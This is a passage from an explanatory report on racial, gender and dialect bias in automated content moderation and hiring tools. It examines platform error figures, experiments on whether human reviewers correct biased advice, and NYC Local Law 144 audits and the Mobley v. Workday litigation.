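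### What the official figures leave out

Meta began publishing precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be right because Meta removes only a small share of posts. People post so much that even the smaller percentage represents many mistakes. Nightingale, writing for The Post Millennial, put the total that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

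Meta estimates precision by having reviewers relabel a sample of removed content. Two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This should catch many careless mistakes. But if both reviewers mistake a harmless AAE post for an insult, its wrongful removal counts as correct. The reviewers also apply Meta's existing rules, so the measure can't show that a rule itself treats men and women differently.

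Precision also reflects the work of both software and people. Instagram's precision rose from above 87% to about 92% while Meta was introducing LLMs, but other things may have changed too. For instance, a bug at the end of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Meta has not broken down any of its published results on its new systems by users' race or gender. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) divides the data by type of violation. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company evaluates each model for fairness before using it, but gives no fairness results. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether a precision of 91% is the same for users of every race and gender.

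Such a breakdown would be especially useful for nudity. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Earlier image classifiers made serious mistakes with pictures of women, and Meta has not reported how many harmless pictures of women the newer systems removed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires somewhat more. Very large platforms must report twice a year on how they use automation to moderate content, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate broken down by official EU language. These reports might show, for example, that a platform's software makes more mistakes in Polish than in German. Meta also breaks down orders from EU governments by country and alleged violation.

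The reports would not reveal most of the biases described so far. The law doesn't require error rates by race, gender or dialect, so mistakes about AAE would be hidden in the overall figure for English. The required breakdown could also miss a gap like the one BSR found, because Arabic is not an official EU language. Each platform also estimates its own error rate, so a lower figure on one platform may only reflect a different way of counting.

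### Why few successful appeals prove little

Platforms also publish how many removals they reverse, and a low number can look like proof of accuracy. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Automated systems detected and took down 186.6 million of them, or 91%. TikTok later restored almost 9 million videos, about 4.4% of all removals. TikTok therefore recognized at least that many mistakes, and the true error rate could be much higher.

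Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, and 1,000 of them are harmless. If users appeal 100 of those 1,000 removals and the platform grants 80 of the appeals, only 0.8% of all removals end in a successful appeal, although 10% were wrong.

Appeals can also give a false comparison between groups. Suppose two groups each lose 500 harmless posts, and 20% of the first group's users appeal but only 5% of the second's. If 80% of appeals succeed in both groups, the platform restores 80 posts for the first group and 20 for the second. The software then appears to have made four times as many mistakes about the first group, even though it made 500 about each. People who expect unfair treatment may be less likely to appeal, so appeals could show the fewest mistakes for the group treated worst.

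The result of an appeal also depends on who decides it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. Meta says people make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. Both could be true if users have to get through automated steps before a person sees the case. In that case, users who give up during those steps would not be counted as successful appeals.

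Appeals are more useful when they add information that the first decision lacked. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting people explain what they had meant by a post. In February 2024, eight in ten people who appealed hate speech removals used this option. A third of those users said the post was a joke, and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. Some of these explanations may have been excuses, but a classifier given only the words of a post can't distinguish those from the honest ones.

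## Do human reviewers catch the machine's bias?

The usual safeguard against a biased tool is a human reviewer who can overrule it. This works only if the reviewer notices the bias or at least makes choices that don't depend on it. In the largest experiment with racially biased hiring advice, people mostly chose the candidates the advice favored. Recruiters on a Danish job platform, however, produced lists of candidates that were fairer to women than the software's.

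### An experiment with racially biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. In each of the 1,526 scenarios they analyzed, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had similar work histories, which other people had rated beforehand. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. All the candidates were men, and their résumés signaled race through names and memberships in groups such as an Asian student union.

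Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Each participant went through four scenarios, the first without advice. In the other three, a green check or a red cross next to each candidate showed whether the AI recommended him. When the advice was neutral, the AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. When it was severely biased, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favored White candidates for these jobs, then gave advice that favored either White or non-White candidates just as strongly.

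Participants had to pick three of the four suitable candidates, so they always took two from one side and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates got the two places:

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favored White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people did | Poorly paid jobs: advice favored White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
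| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, participants favored neither side by a clear margin. With moderately biased advice, their choices showed almost the same bias as the advice. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still sided with it 85% to 91% of the time. The evidence is stronger for severely biased advice, because every result differed significantly from those with no advice and with neutral advice. For moderately biased advice, three of the eight such comparisons were not significant.

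Even a participant who followed the severe advice completely had to invite one non-White candidate, so the 90% is not the share of interviews that went to White candidates. If White candidates get two of the three places 90% of the time, they receive about 63% of the interviews. Their selection rate is then 95%, compared with 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The same calculation for moderate bias gives 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold, although participants had been even-handed when deciding on their own.

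Participants with a low opinion of the advice could still be swayed by it. For well-paid jobs, those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favor White candidates when severely biased advice went against those candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by an average of only 4 points when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognize a familiar kind of bias more easily. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are leads for further research rather than firm results.

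### How far the result reaches

The participants were adults in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. They were not professional recruiters, and when asked how much experience they had in hiring or managing, the most common answer was "a small amount", which 39% chose. Experience made no detectable difference to their decisions, but the study can't show how full-time recruiters would have behaved.

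The four suitable candidates were also so alike that following the AI's advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one. Someone with no preference between two good candidates can reasonably let a recommendation decide. The experiment therefore shows that biased recommendations produce biased choices between similar candidates, but not that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. The result also doesn't quite fit the definition of automation bias, since participants had no evidence that any particular recommendation was wrong.

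The participants also had little chance to spot a pattern, because each saw only one severely biased list. An unbiased AI that recommended two of the four suitable candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time, so one such list would not prove that the AI was biased. A recruiter who uses a tool for months has far more evidence, but will see the pattern only by keeping track of whom the tool recommends.

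### When people could correct the scores

People may resist biased advice more when they can compare it with the candidates' qualifications. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people fill two jobs with the help of a hiring algorithm. The algorithm scored each applicant, and participants could change the scores before making their final selection. Some participants saw biased scores, which differed between similarly qualified German and Turkish applicants.

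When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of the participants who had received biased scores had not noticed the bias. Yet participants with biased scores made more changes to them than participants with unbiased scores did. They could apparently see that individual scores were wrong without realizing that the mistakes followed ethnic lines. Participants who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice the bias, perhaps because changing a score meant comparing applicants' qualifications.

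People with more negative attitudes toward the applicants' group were more likely to miss the bias. A reviewer who shares the tool's bias will find its recommendations reasonable. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach connect this with an earlier study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants in that study did not follow algorithms more in general, but they relied more on a negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Human review may therefore be least reliable for people from negatively stereotyped groups, who need it most.

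### Recruiters at a Danish job platform

The best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Mesut Kaya, who works there, and Toine Bogers, covers 58,765 jobs that the portal's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recruiter searched a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact. An algorithm first offered a list of 100 candidates. Recruiters checked this list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695.

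Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, counting everyone whose CV was available, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top picks, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the algorithm's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list: all | 0.85 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list: from the list | 0.79 |
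| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list: from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters clearly improved on the algorithm. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the algorithm's top picks, women would have had a much smaller share of the contacts. The advantage of combining recruiters and the algorithm over recruiters alone is smaller and less certain. The ratio is 0.854 for the combination and 0.813 for recruiters alone, a difference of 0.041, but the paper reports a difference of 0.063 in its significance test. That is the difference between later searches, at 0.876, and recruiters alone, so it is unclear which comparison the test supports.

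The process was fairest when recruiters searched on their own after seeing the algorithm's list. When they chose from the list, the ratio was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 they achieved without it. The biased recommendations seem to have pulled their choices a little in the same direction, which fits the American experiment. However, the Danish recruiters could then look elsewhere, while the American participants had to choose from the same five people.

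Fairness did not seem to make the lists less useful. Jobs with more equal lists had a very slightly higher share of candidates who responded positively to being contacted. That is a weak measure of quality, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired.

### Why the two studies differ

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from recruiters, so they had less opportunity to favor men deliberately or out of habit. They could also reduce the algorithm's bias without noticing it, just by judging the CVs on relevance. Participants in the American experiment, by contrast, could see each candidate's apparent race. But hiding gender also prevents recruiters from seeing that the list contains too few women.

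The recruiters were also freer to disagree with the algorithm, since they could ignore it entirely. On average, they looked at about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job. Women did better as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they saw in search results and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Careful reading may have made their choices fairer, but nobody randomly gave some recruiters more time than others.

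Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. The algorithm's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. This difference could explain much of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the algorithm.

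A ratio below 1 does not prove that recruiters treated equally qualified women worse. The comparison includes everyone with an available CV, not only people suited to the job, and many Danish occupations are mostly male or mostly female. Within job categories, Kaya and Bogers found ratios of 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Women were overrepresented among candidates for executive positions, with a ratio of 1.39. The ratio favored men in 85% of the 87 categories.

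The studies also measured different kinds of bias. Jobindex's data show what happened to women under a moderate gender imbalance, while the American experiment compared men of different races. The Danish results are somewhat encouraging for companies that hide names and let recruiters search freely, but less so for companies that give recruiters a short ranked list with names on it.

### Does a better tool make recruiters careless?

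Reviewers may pay less attention to a tool that is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a mathematical model of this problem. In a simplified version, a recruiter checks an application only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than the cost of checking:

1 − p > C

Here p is the chance that the advice is right, and C is the cost of checking as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Suppose C is 0.2 and a check always gives the right answer. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks nothing and gets 15% of the decisions wrong, so the more accurate tool leads to more mistakes.

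To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year of experience, to assess 44 job applications. The applications came from real people whose scores on an international math test were available, and recruiters had to pick out those with strong math skills. Some recruiters got no advice. Others got advice that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and each group knew how accurate its advice was.

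Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application and followed the advice less often than those with the 85% tool. They also did better on a ten-point measure that gave more credit for confident correct answers. The difference in how often they made the right decision was not statistically significant. On average, any AI advice was better than none. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker tool's benefit, but they were also more likely to reject correct advice from the perfect tool.

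The popular version of this finding, that good AI makes recruiters worse, omits the tool's own accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical blog post, estimates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without advice, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The better tool was right 85% of the time by itself. If these estimates are correct, recruiters followed the better tool too little, at least on this task, because they must have overturned at least 11 of its correct recommendations per 100 applications, and more if they also fixed some of its mistakes.

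Collins also doubts that the difference between the two tools would replicate. The instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

Recruiters who stop checking a tool because it is usually right would miss its frequent mistakes about a small group, although Dell'Acqua did not measure race or gender bias.

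Recruiters who distrust AI may still follow its recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes a 2022 study by Alain Lacroux and Christelle Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI. Personality traits such as self-confidence affected how they received the AI's advice. But the American participants who called the AI's recommendations poor followed many of them anyway.

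### Moderators and machine advice

Researchers know much less about people who review posts. Most experiments use online crowdworkers instead of trained moderators, and they usually measure accuracy or speed, not whether reviewers correct a model's bias against one group.

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers judge 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten contained subtle prejudice, and ten looked offensive but were harmless, as a profane complaint about the weather might be. Some participants saw an explanation of what each post implied about a group, or why it was harmless.

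Expert explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked offensive. GPT-3.5 explanations improved it by only 2.4 points on the subtle posts. Many of the GPT-3.5 explanations were wrong, and a wrong explanation could mislead people. For one prejudiced post that the model labeled harmless, the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 40%. A platform that uses the same kind of model to flag posts and explain the decisions could therefore make reviewers more confident in the model's mistakes.

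Classifiers often wrongly flag ordinary swearing in African American English (AAE) as abuse, so the gain on harmless posts is the more promising result for AAE speakers. But the experiment did not test dialect, and an explanation from a model that misclassifies AAE could just as easily give a reviewer a reason to uphold a wrongful removal.

Moderators can also decide in advance when to rely on a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 crowdworkers wrote rules based on keywords, such as a particular insult, and the system acted on the model's "toxic" labels only for comments containing those words. This raised the share of flagged comments that were toxic, both for Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and for Reddit comments, which did not. On Reddit, though, combining the rules with the model did no better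 than flagging every comment that contained a chosen word.

These rules save moderators from judging every comment, but they don't remove group bias on their own. A rule that lets the model decide on comments containing a particular swear word could expose AAE speakers to all the model's mistakes about that word. Lai and colleagues measured overall precision, so their experiment could not detect this. They also report trying a version of their model on a real Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments. Those moderators did catch the model's mistakes, at least when there were enough to cause them trouble.

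Advice can weaken some biases while strengthening others. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 users of Chinese consumer platforms judged disputes between customers and merchants. Half also saw suggestions that were presented as an AI's but written by the researchers. Without suggestions, people leaned toward merchants under five conditions, such as when a statement cited platform rules, threatened consequences or offered compensation. The suggestions weakened four of these biases, but they strengthened the effect of citing rules and introduced a new bias toward merchants when a statement linked to an outside source.

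That experiment concerned business disputes, not race or gender, and its suggestions were better than those a real model might give. But it shows why a single measure of bias can be misleading. If the researchers had tested only threats or compensation, they would have concluded that the advice made people fairer.

### The one test with professional moderators

Only one of these moderation experiments used professionals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the general rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labeled, for example as the group under attack. The researchers included some harmless posts and some wrong explanations to imitate a model's mistakes.

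Highlighting made the moderators 1.34 seconds faster per post, or 7.4%. The general rule made no difference to their speed, and in a survey afterwards most moderators said they had looked at it only when in doubt. Neither explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts or when the explanation was wrong. This is a hopeful sign that trained moderators are harder to mislead than crowdworkers, but the lack of a significant change doesn't prove they were never misled.

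The study does not show whether moderators treated different groups' speech alike. It used a public collection of posts, which nearly half of the moderators found different from their usual work. Its simulated model was also more accurate than the systems then available for producing such highlights. Calabrese and colleagues note that published research with real moderators is scarce. Platforms hold records of millions of human reviews and could study how often moderators confirm wrong flags on AAE posts or pictures of women, but none of these experiments had such data.

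### What helps reviewers, and by how much

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's score might help, but none of the experiments above compared this with showing the score first. In the American study, participants chose without advice in their first scenario but never reconsidered the same candidates with advice. At Jobindex, recruiters saw the algorithm's list before searching for themselves, and their later searches were the fairest part of the process. Seeing the advice first is therefore not always harmful if reviewers must then look beyond it.

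Explanations have worked better, but only when they are good. The 7-point gain from expert explanations in the *BIASX* experiment is worthwhile, but no platform can have experts explain every post. Explanations also raised the typical time per post from about 11 seconds to 15, so a team would need over a third more time to review the same number of posts. When reviewers saw only the name of the group a post might target, they took about as long as with full explanations, but their accuracy did not improve and the task felt more demanding. Reserving full explanations for difficult posts might limit the extra work.

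Training on unconscious bias is popular, but its benefit is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the rest take it afterwards. The test, which employers often use in this training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Taking it first seemed to raise preferences for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs by about 13%. The test's timing had a statistically significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant.

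The effect was also for all kinds of advice combined, including no advice, so it is evidence that the test made choices less stereotypical, but not that it taught people to resist a biased machine. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, which suggests that any benefit came from thinking about stereotypes just before deciding. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

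Practice with a tool might also help. At Jobindex, the lists made by recruiters who used the algorithm became fairer over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning its strengths and weaknesses. But the algorithm's own recommendations for those jobs also became fairer, although Jobindex never retrained it. Changes in who had uploaded a CV, or in the kinds of jobs, could have produced both trends.

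More time seems likely to help reviewers, especially compared with the four minutes that the American participants had for five résumés, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. Danish recruiters chose more fairly among the CVs they read closely, but this could have other causes. Freelance recruiters spent more time when they used the weaker tool, but it also gave them different advice, so the effect of time can't be isolated. More time could also lead reviewers to overrule correct recommendations, as experienced recruiters did.

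Improving the advice may work better than training people to resist it. In the American experiment, replacing severely biased advice with neutral advice brought the choices back close to even. This does not always work, because reviewers have their own preferences. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes an earlier study in which researchers gave people lists of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where people strongly preferred one gender.

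### The people a reviewer never sees

All these remedies depend on the reviewer seeing the person or post that the machine got wrong. In the American experiment, the candidates with red crosses were on the screen next to the recommended ones. The freelance recruiters saw every application, and those at Jobindex could search the whole database. Many employers don't show their reviewers every applicant. Employers that used pymetrics typically rejected about 42% of applications unread.

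In the earlier example, a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. If the two groups are equally qualified and a fair recruiter interviews half of each recommended group, 30 men and 21 women get interviews, and the impact ratio is still 0.70. To interview equal numbers, the recruiter would have to accept 71% of the recommended women but only 50% of the recommended men. Even then, the qualified women among the 58 the tool rejected would not get interviews.

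An employer could have its recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications. At pymetrics' average of 2,404 applications per position, about 1,010 would fail the screen. By reading 50 of them, recruiters would learn whether the tool often rejects good applicants, but they would find only about one in twenty of those it had wrongly rejected.

Content moderators may also never see the software's mistakes. They see a post that it wrongly removed only if the author's appeal reaches a person, and they see abuse that it missed only if somebody reports it.

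## Can audits, laws and lawsuits bring the bias to light?

A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time will struggle to notice a pattern of bias, but someone with all the records could find it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. A manager may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know. An investigator can rerun a model with a different name on the application, which isn't possible with a manager's decision.

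Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the trainer, a program that learns from data, from the screener it produces, which scores applicants. To explain a gap in hiring rates, an investigator can check which outcome the trainer had to predict, which examples it learned from and which details it could use, then run the screener on altered applications, all without reading the code. In the earlier example, where managers hired 40 of 50 qualified men but only 20 of 50 qualified women, the investigator would see that the screener predicts those managers' decisions and that changing the proxy for gender cuts a qualified man's score from 0.8 to 0.4.

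The bias can come to light only if the company keeps the model and its training data, outsiders have access to them, and someone has a duty to look. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their later paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), repeats that using algorithms to detect discrimination depends on changes to the law. Pymetrics voluntarily gave researchers access, and they found gaps that its pooled figures had hidden.

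### What a New York City audit computes

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bans the use of an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit from the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

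An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool only passes or fails people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the city's rules use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the top 20:

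| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| In the top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The published audit would show 0.92, although a woman's chance of an interview was less than half a man's.

The rules also let employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data, as long as each one contributes. As the pymetrics data showed, a good pooled ratio can hide a large gap, so an employer whose own ratio is poor could still report the good pooled one.

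Even an accurate impact ratio doesn't compare people with similar qualifications. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would flag hiring decisions favoring one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended it. This measure is closer to what most people mean by unfair treatment, but it requires a reliable way to tell who is qualified, which employers rarely have for the people they rejected.

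The auditor may not see how the tool works, either. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may leave certain periods out of the data if it discloses the choice. The law requires someone to calculate the ratios but provides little of the access that Kleinberg and colleagues consider essential.

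### How employers decide that the law doesn't apply

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city counts a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under its rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. If two employers use the same model, only one of them may need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the output. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts, and outsiders can't check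 how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so publication rates might differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

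Published audits may understate how often hiring tools show bias. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they reported were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear motive to do so.

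Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with a poor impact ratio if it publishes the result, but the published ratio could help an applicant sue under other laws. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination case. Employers with good results are therefore the most likely to publish, and a job seeker who took the published ratios as typical would overtrust the tools.

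The audits also left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups concerned made up less than 2% of the data. The city allows this because small samples give unreliable results, but most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, and called the enforcement ineffective. The city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises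 Improvements*.

The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including ones related to the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 had already published audits, so neither review could find employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But it refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because rejected applicants rarely know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool should have been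 audited.

It isn't clear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to start investigations on its own, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely uses. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

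### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records they would not otherwise publish. The most closely watched lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose platform thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He complained to the EEOC in 2021 and sued Workday on February 21, 2023, after the agency dismissed his complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

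Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, instead of the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a vendor could be liable. According to Law and the Workplace's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but she let him try again. On July 12, 2024, she again rejected the employment agency theory but allowed a claim that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over part of the traditional work of rejecting applicants to Workday's software.

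That ruling made it possible to sue a vendor directly. It did not establish that Workday had discriminated, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), so the case mainly concerns disparate impact.

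On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, in which people with similar claims sue together. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she wrote that the central question for all of them was whether Workday's system put older applicants at a disadvantage. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin noted that its Candidate Skills Match feature rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the order's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

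The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination to those about race, age and disability. In May 2026, they lost two disputes over evidence that are central to whether bias can be detected. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not oblige it to reveal what it found.

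The plaintiffs also asked for data about the people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it because Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers. Some of those customers, however, had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, so each company can send the plaintiffs to another for records that exist. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution. She did order Workday to hand over reports about its own workforce, since it also uses the same AI tools.

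Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests to keep the results confidential. A company may test more honestly if a bad result can't be used against it. But confidentiality also lets a vendor advertise its testing while applicants and employers can't know whether the tool passed.

On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman and colleagues, reports that she allowed claims under California law even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly developed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability and illness, such as patterns consistent with medical treatment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American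 applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, which leaves open whether it had merit.

Workday calls the claims false. It says its technology looks only at job qualifications and "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if this is true, proxies for those traits could still produce a disparate impact.

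The plaintiffs have also asked to represent larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI features had scored most of the 15,000 people, and that each employer decides which features to turn on and whom to reject. The plaintiffs' data didn't include age, so their expert had not analyzed it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on whether the software had caused the rejections.

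Workday added that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a long run of rejections as proof of algorithmic bias. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so the comparison doesn't show whether turning on a feature changed the rejection rate for older or Black applicants. Finding that out would require applicant data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

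Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims separately, and few people can afford an expert to analyze a vendor's software. Her decision would not settle whether the software is biased, and no court has ruled on that in the nearly four years since Mobley sued.

Some accounts of the case mention 1.1 billion rejected applications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, attributes the number to court filings and describes it as applications rejected using Workday's software tools. It is not a count of people rejected by AI, because Workday's platform also handles applications for employers who don't use the AI features.

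### Kistler v. Eightfold

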